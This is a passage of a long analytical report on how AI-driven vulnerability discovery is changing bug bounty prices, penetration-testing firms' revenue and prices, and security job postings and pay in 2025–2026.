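| Supply-chain compromise: a way to tamper with Google's code or the packages users download | $3,134 to $31,337 | $1,337 to $13,337 | Open |
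| Product vulnerability: a flaw in the code itself, such as a memory error | $500 to $7,500 | $101 to $3,134 | Closed |

Google closed the bug bounty category in which an AI model can read a file, suggest a memory error and write a convincing report within minutes. It kept the category for supply-chain flaws, where the top reward is about four times as high. These flaws often lie in how a project has set up its accounts, permissions and automated build system, although AI agents can examine many of those settings too.

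### Google's new price list

*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Google cut its payments for Chrome flaws and raised its top Android rewards. Google also said it preferred short reports with a working demonstration. A long written analysis used to suggest that the researcher understood the flaw, but a model can now produce one at almost no cost. Google's engineers can also have their own model explain a crash once they can reproduce it.

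Google's highest new reward, $1.5 million, is for an attack that takes over a Pixel phone and its separate security chip without the owner tapping anything, and that survives a restart. The same attack earns up to $750,000 if it doesn't survive a restart. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that Google aimed the changes at types of flaw that automated tools struggle to find. For Chrome, SecurityWeek reports that a complete chain of exploits still earns up to $250,000, and that Google pays a bonus of the same amount for defeating MiraclePtr, a protection against a common kind of memory error.

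Google's own AI systems help explain why it would pay less for routine findings. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an internal agent called PageBreak that has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in Google's web applications. These flaws let an attacker run code in another user's browser. Outsiders can't collect a reward for a flaw that PageBreak finds first. In the July 2024 price list that Wang and colleagues reproduce, Google offered outsiders up to $10,000 for a cross-site scripting flaw on an ordinary Google site, up to $20,000 on its most sensitive sites, and $200 to $500 on minor ones.

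This is the clearest case of AI replacing bounty hunters' work, because the company used to pay people for the same kind of finding. The count of 500 flaws is only a rough guide to bounty hunters' lost income, since many of the flaws may have been on minor sites and outsiders might never have found some of them.

### What a higher reward bought before AI

Google's new price list is based on the assumption that people will search for harder flaws if the pay is high enough. The best evidence on that assumption comes from Wang and colleagues' study of the July 2024 increase, which raised the maximum reward in Google's main programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Google raised rewards most for flaws in its most sensitive systems and did not change them for flaws in its least important systems. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct vulnerabilities outsiders reported each month from January 2023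 to December 2024, and compared the trend with two other Google programmes whose price lists did not change.

The table shows their monthly averages. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the increase in monthly spending divided by the increase in the number of flaws. The categories overlap, since an excellent report can describe a serious flaw.

| Type of flaw | Flaws per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Cost of each additional flaw |
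|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | $17,100 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | $16,800 |

Each additional flaw that the higher rewards brought in cost Google much more than the average reward, because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported at the old prices. An extra report of exceptional quality cost about the same as an extra severe flaw. Google especially values exceptional reports because its engineers can act on them more easily. The higher rewards also brought better findings, as the share of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose roughly sevenfold while the share in ordinary Google applications halved.

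The evidence that rewards caused the increase in reports is fairly good for the most sensitive systems but weak for the total. Reports of flaws in those systems jumped in the month of the change by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.028), while the jump across all flaws was well within ordinary variation (p = 0.27). The comparison programmes also have a weakness. Their average payment rose by 76% even though their price lists did not change, so average payments depend heavily on what people happen to find.

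These results suggest why AI would push a company towards Google's new prices. Pesoli and colleagues put the computing cost of one of Anthropic's search campaigns at no more than $833 per unchecked finding. The comparison is rough because that campaign covered different software. But a company that can search its own code at anything like that price has little reason to spend $11,500 to attract one more outside report of an ordinary flaw. Paying more still makes sense for flaws that its models miss.

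The study also found that, as AI tools spread during 2025, the total number of flaws kept growing until at least September, and more newcomers joined and succeeded. But reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems, and reports of exceptional quality, seemed to taper off in the later months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hardest flaws may have become more difficult to find after so many turned up in late 2024, and that AI may have made it easier for beginners to start. They do not claim to know the causes, because Google and other companies also changed their programmes that year.

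### Exploit brokers and the price of rare skill

Exploit brokers also put a price on work that few people can do, though Wang and colleagues note that brokers want only a narrow selection of flaws. In 2024, Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, about three to five times Google's new maximum for a Pixel, but Crowdfense was also paying for exclusive access.

If AI made it easy to take over a well-defended phone, many more sellers would approach brokers and prices should fall. The Crowdfense offer is not evidence either way, because it predates the models that write good exploits. Google's decisions in spring 2026 are more useful evidence. Google knew by then what Mythos Preview could do, but it raised the reward for a complete phone attack and kept the reward for a complete Chrome attack the same, which suggests it still expected such work to be scarce.

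However, a posted maximum is a weaker signal than a completed sale. According to Computing, Google's largest single payout was $605,000, for an Android flaw in 2022. Offering $1.5 million costs a company nothing until somebody meets the conditions, and lets it advertise confidence in the phone's security. The price also depends on the target as well as the researcher's skill. Phone makers keep adding protections, so an attack can become more expensive even as each researcher becomes more capable.

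Microsoft's maximum bounties are much lower, at $100,000 for a flaw in its cloud services and $250,000 for one in software that runs on customers' own machines, according to ITPro. The few researchers who can break into the best-defended targets can earn more elsewhere, and they have less to fear from falling bounty prices than those who report routine flaws.

### Who can still take part

Lower rewards reduce the number of weak reports only if senders care about the size of the reward. Someone whose automated pipeline costs a few cents per report will keep submitting for even a small chance of $100. Programmes have therefore added rules about who may submit and what a report must contain.

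Bugcrowd now permanently bans accounts that send reports in bulk to collect its verdicts on them. It reviews any account that sends ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend it for 30 days if the reports came from AI or other automation without proper checking. Users with ten invalid reports must also prove their identity before they can submit again. Bugcrowd also prohibits using automation to claim common flaws as soon as a programme opens, before showing that the flaws do any harm. This protects slower researchers who verify their findings.

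The ten-in-a-row test distinguishes beginners from pipelines that produce mostly invalid reports fairly well. If each of a beginner's reports has an independent 20% chance of being valid, the first ten will all be invalid about 11% of the time. For a pipeline whose reports are valid 2% of the time, that chance rises to 82%. The identity check is less precise because the original notice sets the threshold at ten invalid reports without saying they must be consecutive, so an honest, busy hunter could eventually reach it. The check may also deter people who use a pseudonym because their employer or government is hostile to hacking.

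According to Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, new researchers can send only a limited number of reports, while those with a good record move through triage faster. Reputation is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, but reviewers may already rely on it too much. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025), a study of why programmes reject reports, found that researchers with high reputations got better outcomes than those with low ones even when their reports were nearly identical. A newcomer who finds a real flaw therefore risks an unfair rejection, which lowers their reputation further.

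Requirements for proof exclude people who lack the skill to meet them. In March 2026 Google began to require stronger evidence for some open-source flaws, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service, or a patch that the project had already accepted. The Google passage that CSO Online (2026) quotes sets this standard without prohibiting AI, although the article reports it as a ban on AI-generated submissions. An AI-assisted finder can meet the standard, sometimes more easily than a person working without AI.

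Fuzzing rarely catches logic errors, so someone who finds one would probably have to get a patch accepted instead. That requires programming skill and a maintainer with time to review the patch. The rule could therefore discourage some of the findings that automated tools are least likely to make.

Microsoft used to accept reports at three levels of quality, including "low" quality reports without a reliable demonstration, which it encouraged people to send if they could manage nothing better. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* says that reports sent since 20 October 2026 must meet new requirements for a "complete" report. The higher standards move some of the checking from Microsoft's staff to the finder, which is reasonable when the finder has an AI agent that can do it cheaply. But someone who notices a worrying fault by accident may not have the time or knowledge to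 complete the report.

Stricter rules also risk driving away capable researchers. eSecurity Planet reports that during Microsoft's record year, a bounty hunter using the name Nightmare Eclipse published working exploits for unpatched flaws and accused the company of mishandling reports and withholding payment. The accusations may be unfair, and one dispute is weak evidence of how researchers generally behave. But a researcher who decides that the official route is not worth the trouble can publish exploits instead, a risk that the bounty model of Oyama and colleagues leaves out.

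### Falling demand, repricing or a sorting problem

Microsoft's total bounty payments rose by about 18% in the year to June 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that Google expected its 2026 total to exceed the 2025 record even though individual payments might drop. These totals suggest that companies don't simply want less human discovery, which should have reduced total payments. But the figures cover only rich companies and don't separate people working alone from people running AI agents, so Microsoft may have paid more people for discovery while buying less human effort per flaw.

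The changes at the large companies look more like repricing than falling demand. Google now pays less for findings that AI makes plentiful and more for those that automated tools still miss. Microsoft's average payment per report also fell, although the company did not announce a general cut. Professional hunters can move to harder targets, as some did at Google in 2024, but this option is open mainly to those who already have the skill. For everyone else, repricing feels much like falling demand, because the flaws they know how to find now earn less or nothing.

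Bugcrowd disputes the optimistic view that bad reports are a temporary sorting problem and that programmes will reopen once they can filter them out. It compares the situation to email spam, which took about a decade to bring under control, and argues that an invented vulnerability takes far more work to recognise than a junk email. Bugcrowd sells triage, so it benefits if customers believe the problem will last. Still, automated filters had limits in 2025. *From Reviewers’ Lens* found that models including GPT-5 tended to accept invalid reports, though they improved when given a list of the reasons human reviewers reject reports.

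Better models should also reduce the sorting problem, because more of the reports they help write will be genuine. This happened at curl within months. But genuine reports create repair work, and the Internet Bug Bounty closed for lack of repair capacity even though it paid only for confirmed flaws. Even Google may face this limit. Keverenge reports that the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, claim AI findings have left Google "completely overwhelmed" and have affected how it delivers Android fixes. The developers are outside Google's process and often criticise it, and Google's willingness to spend more on bounties suggests the strain is not widespread.

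Large companies are therefore best described as repricing their bounties, while many open-source bounties have lost both their purpose and their funding. Paying for repairs would give open-source bounties a new purpose. Poireault notes that when Google closed part of its open-source programme, it directed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to open-source code. The redesign due in early 2027 will show whether Google still wants to buy ordinary open-source flaws from outsiders. If it reopens the category at the old prices with better filters, the main problem was sorting reports. If Google instead pays only for flaws submitted with a tested patch, bounty hunters will also need to become software developers.

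## Prices and accounts of penetration-testing and red-team firms

Consultancies that charge by the day are paid even if somebody else finds a flaw first, unlike bounty hunters. But if software can do the searching, clients may buy fewer days or pay less for each one. The most detailed public evidence on whether this is happening comes from NCC Group, a British security company with about 1,800 staff. NCC Group's *Capital Markets Event* (2026), an investor presentation, reports that its testing revenue fell from £126 million in the year to September 2023 to £88 million two years later. That 30% drop came before the strongest AI models appeared, and revenue then levelled off.

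### How firms price a test

Once a consultancy and its client agree on the scope of a test, the consultancy estimates how many days the work will take and multiplies that number by a day rate. The price normally covers the testing and a written report, and often a retest to check that the client's fixes work.

NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025* describes several ways that clients pay for its work. On a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the days consultants work. On a fixed-price contract, the firm commits to a total based on its estimate. Some clients pay evenly over a set period for a continuing service. The company takes its day rates from an unpublished internal price list.

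The type of contract determines who benefits when AI saves time. Suppose a test takes ten days at $1,500 a day, and each day costs the firm $900 in pay and other direct costs. AI then cuts the test to six days. These numbers are invented and exclude the model's fees. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs.

| Situation | Price | Direct cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
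| Ten days, without AI | $15,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 | 40% |
| Six days, billed by the day | $9,000 | $5,400 | $3,600 | 40% |
| Six days, at the old fixed price | $15,000 | $5,400 | $9,600 | 64% |
| Six days, after competition cuts the fixed price by 30% | $10,500 | $5,400 | $5,100 | 49% |

In the last row, the firm's margin is higher than before AI, but it earns less from each test and needs 40% less labour. A firm can therefore have a record margin while the business for testers shrinks.

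### Why clients buy tests they may not need

Many clients commission a test because a customer or regulator wants evidence of one. A business customer may ask its supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the supplier's security controls, or for certification to the international standard ISO 27001. NCC Group expects more work from EU laws such as DORA, which covers financial firms, and NIS2, which covers essential services. According to CERT-EU, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities from September 2026 and to comply fully by December 2027.

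If a contract or law requires an independent test, a company has to buy one even when its own AI tools have already found the same flaws, because its own results don't count as independent evidence. This keeps up demand for tests, but it protects human testers only if the rule, or the auditor who applies it, requires a person to do the test. XBOW (2025) advertises a fully automated test with "compliance-ready" documentation and quotes a customer who used one to prepare for SOC 2. Aikido, a competing vendor, makes a similar claim in its Amazon Web Services listing and says its test matches the depth of two weeks of manual work.

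Mike Maddison, then NCC Group's chief executive, told analysts in June 2026 that regulators increasingly require independent human oversight, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *NCC Group H1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). He didn't name a rule that requires it. Demand that depends on regulation can fall if the rules are relaxed, and a timeline in the company's annual report includes a possible future in which governments relax security rules to help growth and competition.

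### Published prices for automated tests

Vendors of automated tests publish more prices than consultancies do. However, *AI Penetration Testing Cost*, a price guide from Penetrify, which sells such tests, says that most of the company's competitors give only private quotes and that the rest charge by different units. The table lists some of the public prices.

| Offer | Date | Price | What the buyer gets |
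|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | November 2025 | From $6,000 | One test, with a report within five business days |
| XBOW, as recorded by Penetrify | July 2026 | $4,000 or $8,000 | One test of a simple or a complex application |
| XBOW, on AWS | November 2026 | $50,000 | A 12-month package of credits, with free retests |
| Penetrify | August 2026 | From $100 a month | A subscription, with retests |
| Amazon's own service, on AWS | Undated | $50 per task-hour | Automated testing, metered by the second |
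| Another vendor, on AWS | Undated | $3,000 | One test, to use within 12 months |

XBOW's starting price fell by a third between November 2025 and July 2026. This may overstate the change, because the $4,000 test was for lightweight applications with few connected features. CodeAnt AI (2026), a competitor, found that XBOW had removed per-test prices from its pricing page by 23 July. The listing for the $50,000 credit package doesn't specify how much testing a credit buys, so it can't be used to work out a new price per test. The same money would have bought twelve of the $4,000 tests, so the package suits companies with many applications to check.

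A test often runs many tasks at once, and Amazon charges for their combined time. A test that used 80 task-hours would cost $4,000, even if it finished in an afternoon.

XBOW claims that a traditional test often costs $10,000 to $35,000 or more and can take 35 to 100 days from scheduling to final report. On those figures, XBOW's own tests in July cost about a tenth to four fifths as much as a human test. XBOW has an interest in making human tests look expensive, and it does not describe the tests behind its range. It also tests only web applications and their APIs, while NCC Group's testers also examine products from phones to car chargers.

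No reliable price series exists for human penetration tests or red-team exercises. Consultancies negotiate most fees in private, and the scope varies so much that two exercises with the same name may have little in common. Public prices therefore can't show whether human day rates fell in 2026. Model fees, such as the $59 an hour for the ARTEMIS agent that beat most professionals, are a poor substitute because they leave out the vendor's software, support and profit.

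### Testing revenue at NCC Group

NCC Group reports testing under "technical assurance services", which includes penetration tests, application security and attack simulation, which is close to red teaming. The annual figures below come from its investor presentation, and the half-year figures from its *Unaudited interim results for the period ended 31 March 2026* (2026). They exclude businesses the company has sold.

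| | Year to September 2023 | Year to September 2024 | Year to September 2025 | Six months to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing revenue | £126m | £103m | £88m | £45.0m |
| North America | £64m | £51m | £40m | Not published |
| UK | £53m | £43m | £41m | Not published |
| All cyber revenue | £239m | £239m | £227m | £118.4m |
| Testing as a share of cyber revenue | 53% | 43% | 39% | 38% |

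North America accounts for £24 million of the £38 million fall. Guy Ellis, then the finance chief, blamed much of the decline on that region and on testing work for large technology companies that had surged during the pandemic, according to MarketBeat's *NCC Group Capital Markets Day*. Maddison attributed the drop in American work to clients moving testing in-house, automating more of it, using fewer suppliers, finishing projects or spending the money on other things. The pandemic surge does not fully explain the fall, because UK testing revenue also fell, by £12 million, mostly in the year to September 2024.

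AI vulnerability discovery can explain little of this. The company had written off £31.9 million of goodwill in its North American security business by May 2024, when AI models still failed most apprentice-level security tasks. Older automation may have contributed, but the accounts don't measure its effect.

Testing revenue then held steady. It was £45.0 million in the six months to March 2026, up 5.1% from the previous six months. Compared with a year earlier, it fell 1.3%, or rose 0.2% after adjusting for exchange rates, so the company's statement that all its services grew is true of testing only after that adjustment. Growth in the UK offset a further decline in North America. XBOW sold its on-demand test for more than four of those months, with no visible effect on the company's testing revenue.

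Those are also the last figures that separate testing from other services, and they end about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. NCC Group's *FY26 trading update and new CEO appointed* gives only a total for the year to September 2026. The company expects cyber revenue of about £235 million, up 3.7% after adjusting for exchange rates. Subtracting the first half leaves about £117 million for April to September, about 1% more than in the same months of 2025, compared with growth of 5.7% in the first half.

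Growth therefore slowed just as cheap discovery became widely known. This is weak evidence that AI took work from testers, because the slowdown could have come from any of the company's services. Its consulting business, for example, had an exceptionally good second half in 2025, which made growth harder a year later. The company plans to publish audited results on 10 December 2026, and a breakdown by service would show whether testing shrank.

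### A record margin with fewer American staff

In the same trading update, the company forecasts a record gross margin of 38.4% for its cyber business, up 1.8 percentage points. It publishes margins by region, not by service, so testing could be much more or less profitable than the average. Ellis attributed the record first-half margin to moving work between countries more efficiently, greater use of AI, better pricing and other savings, but didn't say how much each contributed.

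Job cuts also helped, and NCC Group gives them as the main reason its North American gross margin rose from 22.4% to 27.6% over the year to March 2026. The increase is hard to interpret because the margin was 34.5% in the six months in between, and because part of the profit appears under Asia-Pacific when staff in Manila work for an American client. The Manila office opened in January 2023 and now employs about 240 people, some of them in support roles.

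Across testing and consulting, utilisation (the share of consultants' available time that clients pay for) rose from 70.4% in the year to September 2025 to 76.0% in the following six months, so each consultant billed about 8% more time. Yet combined revenue from the two services was only about 4% higher than in an average half of the previous year. Either the company had fewer consultants, or it earned less for each day they billed, or both, for a combined fall of roughly 4%. Cheaper staff in Manila, job cuts in America and discounts to clients would each have this effect, and the published figures can't separate them.

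The company reported about 1,800 staff in both March and October 2026, but these figures are too rounded to show whether the number of testers changed. It aims to cut annual costs by £25 million by 2028, and severance made up most of its £1.1 million in reorganisation costs in the first half. American employees have lost jobs, but it is not known whether the company now employs fewer testers worldwide.

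It is also only one firm, and it depends unusually heavily on large American technology companies, which can automate their own testing more easily than most clients can. A small consultancy that tests hospitals or local councils may have had very different results that year.

### Clients who do their own testing

CERT-EU shows how a client can replace part of the testing it would otherwise buy. In the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff built a penetration-testing system from publicly available models. Following the stages of a professional test, the system's agents map the target and read its source code, look for vulnerabilities, try to exploit them, write patches and produce a report. A separate agent specialises in each area of vulnerability. Every agent can explore the whole target without a fixed script and build on what other agents have added to a shared store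 of discoveries.

The system consistently found real, exploitable flaws in the kinds of applications organisations use every day, and CERT-EU reported all of them to the maintainers. The system still needs people to validate its results and review patches, which CERT-EU found labour-intensive. CERT-EU also advises organisations to keep a person in charge of decisions about exploiting and disclosing flaws. Its analysts helped choose realistic attack scenarios, and its incident responders used the agents' behaviour to write rules for detecting intruders.

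CERT-EU has not published the system's running costs, the number of flaws it found or any reduction in outside testing. Most organisations lack a team with experience in attacks, AI and incident response, but they can rent such a system instead of building one. A customer who reviewed XBOW on AWS in November 2026 reported that it had automated most of the company's manual vulnerability assessment and greatly reduced the load on its security engineers. The reviewer judged the price reasonable after estimating what an outside vendor or the in-house team would charge for the same work. This is a single favourable review, but it suggests that automated testing replaces work by salaried staff as well as by consultants.

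### Who can use the strongest models

Access to the most capable models depends partly on who is applying. Project Glasswing admitted large partners and organisations that maintain critical software. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive work such as analysing programs without their source code, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to CERT-EU, that programme was for verified defenders and teams that secure critical software.

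Established firms can meet such conditions more easily than independent testers, who may have no employer to vouch for them and no critical system to look after. Testers who don't meet them get more refusals from the public models and take longer to do the same job. AI companies have also paid established security firms to check findings and help write patches, which gives those firms experience with the new tools.

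Maddison told analysts that NCC Group, despite its size, was not part of the Glasswing programme, although it worked with clients on matters related to frontier models. Glasswing mainly helped software owners and maintainers, who can use it to find flaws before any outside tester arrives. That leaves fewer easy findings for consultancies of every size.

Independents' disadvantage should shrink in ordinary vulnerability discovery, since CERT-EU needed only public models, open-weight models were only months behind, and Amazon's metered service has no minimum fee. The disadvantage may last longer in exploit writing, where open-weight models were much further behind. Red teams depend on exploit writing more than routine testers do, so restricted access could make it harder for independents to move into red teaming, the better-protected part of the market.

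### Routine tests as a cheap subscription

Software may change many times between annual penetration tests. Once a company has set up an automated test, it can rerun the test for each new release at little extra cost. XBOW already includes unlimited retests, and its customer credited the product with shortening release cycles. A human tester who charges by the day can't compete with that on price or speed. XBOW claims on its AWS listing that more than 200 security teams use its product.

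Maddison told analysts that NCC Group already used AI for much of its infrastructure testing, with skilled staff overseeing it, and was extending this to web applications. The company's sales plan treats an ordinary penetration test as a way to win a client. The plan values further consulting at four times the initial work, and a long-term managed service at twenty times. A firm that expects to earn its money later can sell the first test cheaply, which puts pressure on consultancies that sell only tests.

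The accounts give this prediction limited support. Managed services grew from 18% of the company's cyber revenue in 2022 to 34% in 2025, but they include round-the-clock monitoring for intruders, so the growth doesn't show that clients replaced annual tests with subscriptions. The share then barely moved, from 33.7% to 33.8% over the year to March 2026. The consultancy L.E.K., in forecasts that NCC Group showed investors, expects the combined testing market in the UK, Europe and North America to grow 4.4% a year, from about £10.5 billion in 2025 to £13 billion in 2030. That is half the rate forecast for security services as a whole. The forecasts may be optimistic, because they predate Mythos Preview.

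### Higher demand for expert red teams

A red team tests whether an organisation would notice an intruder and respond in time, which a list of flaws cannot show. In NCC Group's interim results, Maddison argued that as automated tools remove simple flaws, the remaining routes into a company should depend more on how its systems, staff and procedures interact. Maddison added that clients now find it harder to decide what to fix, and to fix it, than to detect flaws. NCC Group benefits if clients agree, but the experiment by Yu and colleagues offers some independent support, since the agent got past the outer network only when a tester directed it.

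AI can also make one expert far more productive. XBOW reports that a single researcher working with its agents combined three vulnerabilities into a complete attack on Chrome and won the first $250,000 reward Google paid for such an attack in 2026. Experts who can do this should be able to charge more, but if one person can do work that once took a team, clients may need fewer experts.

NCC Group's accounts show clients buying more advice, which is only indirect evidence of demand for red teams. In the six months to March 2026, its cyber revenue was £6.4 million higher than a year earlier. Consulting contributed £4.2 million of the increase, managed services contributed £2.3 million, and testing contributed nothing. Maddison also reported a 23% rise in average order value and new American projects to prepare financial firms for models like Mythos Preview. NCC Group counts attack simulation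 and routine tests together, so red-team revenue could have grown while revenue from routine testing fell by the same amount.

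## Job postings, employment and pay

NCC Group's accounts describe one firm and don't show how many testers it employs. Job postings cover thousands of employers, but the main counts of security postings for 2026 contradict each other. The job sites Indeed and Glassdoor recorded growth of about 10%, while the staffing firm CyberSN recorded a fall of more than a quarter.

Indeed supplied its figures to the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and Cisco published them. Glassdoor's figure appeared in a New York Times article that Gizmodo's *There's at Least One Job That AI Isn't Killing* summarises. CyberSN reported the fall in its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), which analyses postings from the data provider JobSpikr.

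| Count | Area | Months | Change from the same months a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | G7 countries | April to September 2025 | +6.8% |
| Indeed | G7 countries | October 2025 to March 2026 | +9.5% |
| Glassdoor | Probably the US | January to March 2026 | +11% |
| CyberSN | US | January to September 2026 | −26.4% |

### Why the counts disagree

Indeed's and Glassdoor's figures stop in March and CyberSN's run to September, but this difference does not explain their opposite trends, because CyberSN's count was already falling while the others rose. Subtracting CyberSN's nine-month totals from its full-year totals leaves 93,227 postings for October to December 2024 and 72,146 for the same months of 2025, a drop of 23%. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, reports that September was the only month of 2026 in which CyberSN's count exceeded its 2025 figure, so the count was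 also down on the previous year in January, February and March, when Glassdoor reported growth.

CyberSN counts only American postings, which could explain part of the gap with Indeed. This could explain the whole gap only if postings rose remarkably in the rest of the G7. If the US had half of the G7's postings and lost a fifth of them, postings in the other six countries would have to rise by 39% to produce Indeed's 9.5% increase.

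The counts also use different definitions of a security job. CyberSN sorts postings into 45 roles according to the work they describe, and its total includes security salespeople and privacy lawyers. In the G7 data, eight technical and compliance roles make up 80% of postings. The two sources also differ on AI skills. In Indeed's data, the share of postings that require them doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. In CyberSN's data, the share that mention AI or machine learning fell from 15.1% to 14.6% (Coker, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*). More postings should mention AI than require it, so CyberSN's share should be higher if both sources cover similar jobs and search for similar terms.

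Repeat postings could widen the gap further, because an employer may advertise one vacancy on several sites and renew it every month until someone accepts the job. CyberSN uses data with duplicates removed, while the consortium's description of its method doesn't mention duplicates. If jobs became harder to fill, a count that includes repeats would rise even if the number of vacancies stayed the same.

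Counts of job postings also depend on how many websites they cover. EconoTimes' *Canadian Cybersecurity Postings Rise as Junior Share Falls to 1.5%* (2026) reports an increase in postings in Canada in the third quarter of 2026, but the industry network that counted them warned that it had widened its coverage of job boards, which limits comparisons with earlier quarters.

CyberSN's headline figure also depends heavily on the year used for comparison. For January to September, CyberSN counted about 273,500 postings in 2023, 244,900 in 2024, 320,200 in 2025 and 235,800 in 2026. The 2026 total is 26% below 2025 but only 4% below 2024. CyberSN says it can't tell whether employers need fewer people or the market has returned to normal after an unusually strong year. A temporary change in JobSpikr's coverage could also have produced some of the 2025 jump.

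CyberSN's data are the most useful for the US because they cover four years and exclude duplicates. They suggest that American employers advertised about as many security jobs in 2026 as in 2024, and about 14% fewer than in 2023. This doesn't match the hiring spree Gizmodo described, but the decline since 2023 isn't a collapse either. None of these sources counts hires.

### Senior and junior jobs

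Across the G7, postings with a senior title rose 65.0% in the half-year to March 2026, while postings with a junior title rose 5.9%. In the previous half-year, senior postings rose 46.1% and junior postings fell 0.6%. These figures are limited evidence that employers have turned away from beginners, because 92.6% of postings have neither kind of title. Only 6.7% have a senior title and 0.7% a junior one.

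Given those shares and total growth of 9.5%, postings with neither a junior nor a senior title must have grown by about 5.5% to 7%, depending on which year the shares describe. Junior-titled postings therefore grew at roughly the same rate as most of the market, while senior-titled postings grew faster.

Part of the growth in senior postings may be a change in wording. Cisco acknowledges that a job title is partly a marketing choice. If employers had added a word such as "senior" to another 2 to 4% of postings without changing the jobs, that would explain all of the extra growth.

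Many jobs for beginners also don't have a junior title. CyberSN classes 9.5% of American postings as entry level, nearly fourteen times the share of junior titles in the G7. More than a third of these entry-level postings are in governance, risk and compliance, the work of tracking an organisation's risks and satisfying auditors and regulators. Entry-level jobs make up 24.1% of postings in that field, compared with 7.3% in defence, the group that runs and monitors security controls. Offensive security, which CyberSN defines as penetration testing, red teaming and application security, had only about 1,100 entry-level postings nationwide in nine months.

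Canada's figures are lower still. For the third quarter, the network counted 11 junior or entry-level jobs among 728 postings, or 1.5%, down from 4.1% in an earlier count. The fall is weak evidence of a trend because the numbers are small and the coverage changed, but the latest count suggests that Canadian beginners had very few advertised jobs to apply for.

Job postings don't record the age of the person hired, but payroll and employment studies can. The best-known of these studies covers the whole economy. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, published in August 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This figure combines many occupations and doesn't isolate security. The effect in security could be smaller if AI makes attacks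 cheaper and so increases the need for defenders, or larger because AI is good at the routine alert-sorting that many beginners do.

### Testers, application security and operations

Penetration testing shows the clearest decline. Zorz reports that American job postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half in the first nine months of 2026. That is almost twice the fall for all security jobs, so testers' share of security postings shrank by roughly 30%. Postings for testers fell by 26.6% between the second and third quarters alone.

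The timing makes AI a more plausible cause of the fall in postings for testers than of the fall across the whole market. CyberSN's total was already down 23% in late 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the totals for the three quarters of 2026 stayed within 1.5% of one another. Postings for testers kept falling after the announcement in April. A summer lull probably doesn't explain that decline, because July is normally the busiest month for security postings.

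This is only one quarter of data on a small occupation. NCC Group's accounts show that clients were already moving tests in-house before the strongest models appeared, and that shift could still be reducing recruitment. Postings can also fall without testers losing their jobs, because a consultancy whose consultants gain billable time can stop recruiting and keep its existing staff.

Red teams fared a little better, but not as well as consultancies' optimism suggested. Postings for red teamers rose 29% between 2023 and 2024, according to SC Media's *Cybersecurity job market faces disruptions*, which summarises an earlier CyberSN report. They fell 12.4% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Clients may still be buying more red-team exercises if each specialist can now do more of them, but there is no sign yet that meeting this demand requires more specialists.

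By contrast, postings for application security engineers, whose work includes getting flaws repaired, rose 9.9% in the same quarter. Economic models predict this pattern, with less demand for people who only find flaws and more for people who get them fixed. Over a longer period, though, CyberSN's "product security" group, mostly engineers who build security checks into software development, fell from 14.3% of postings in 2023 to 12.8% in 2026.

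Demand for repair work is hard to see in these figures because ordinary software developers do much of it, and their jobs aren't counted as security jobs. Demand for vulnerability management, which means tracking known flaws and getting them patched, is almost as hard to measure. It isn't among the eight most advertised security roles in the G7, but the consortium lists it as a skill of security operations analysts. An employer could therefore hire more people for this work without posting more jobs under that name.

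Postings for security analysts, CyberSN's closest category to security operations, fell 11.3% between the second and third quarters. Postings for security analysts and security engineers had already declined steadily from 2022 to 2024, which CyberSN attributed to AI-driven automation and companies' growing use of outside monitoring services. Today's AI agents barely existed for most of that period, so older automation and outsourcing probably caused more of the decline than agents did.

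New specialties have replaced very few of the lost postings. Postings for AI security engineers rose by 268% in a year to about 2,400, or 1% of the American total. That added roughly 1,750 postings, while postings for all security jobs fell by more than 84,000.

Contract work is also becoming more common in offensive security. It made up 9.7% of postings in 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier, while its share across all security jobs rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Employers might choose contractors if they expect a temporary surge of findings, or if they don't know how much human testing they will still need in a year.

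### The pay premium for AI skills

In the six months to March 2026, American security job postings that required AI skills advertised a median salary 14.9% above the median for all security postings. Cisco, which took the figure from the labour-data company Lightcast, calls the premium real. These jobs do advertise higher pay, but the comparison doesn't show that a tester who learns to use AI will earn 14.9% more.

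Employers that ask for AI skills may also want more experience, offer more technical roles, or be richer companies in expensive cities, all of which can affect pay. Suppose, as an invented example, that experienced people earn $180,000 and everyone else earns $110,000, whether or not they use AI. If 60% of the jobs that require AI skills go to experienced people, average pay in those jobs is $152,000. If experienced people hold 32% of all security jobs, the overall average is $132,400. Jobs that require AI skills then pay 15% more than average, even though the skills don't raise anyone's pay.

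A fairer comparison would use postings from the same employer, for the same role and experience level, with and without the AI requirement. It still wouldn't account for differences between the people hired, because workers who learned AI tools early may already have been more capable or ambitious. Advertised pay can also differ from what the new hire earns.

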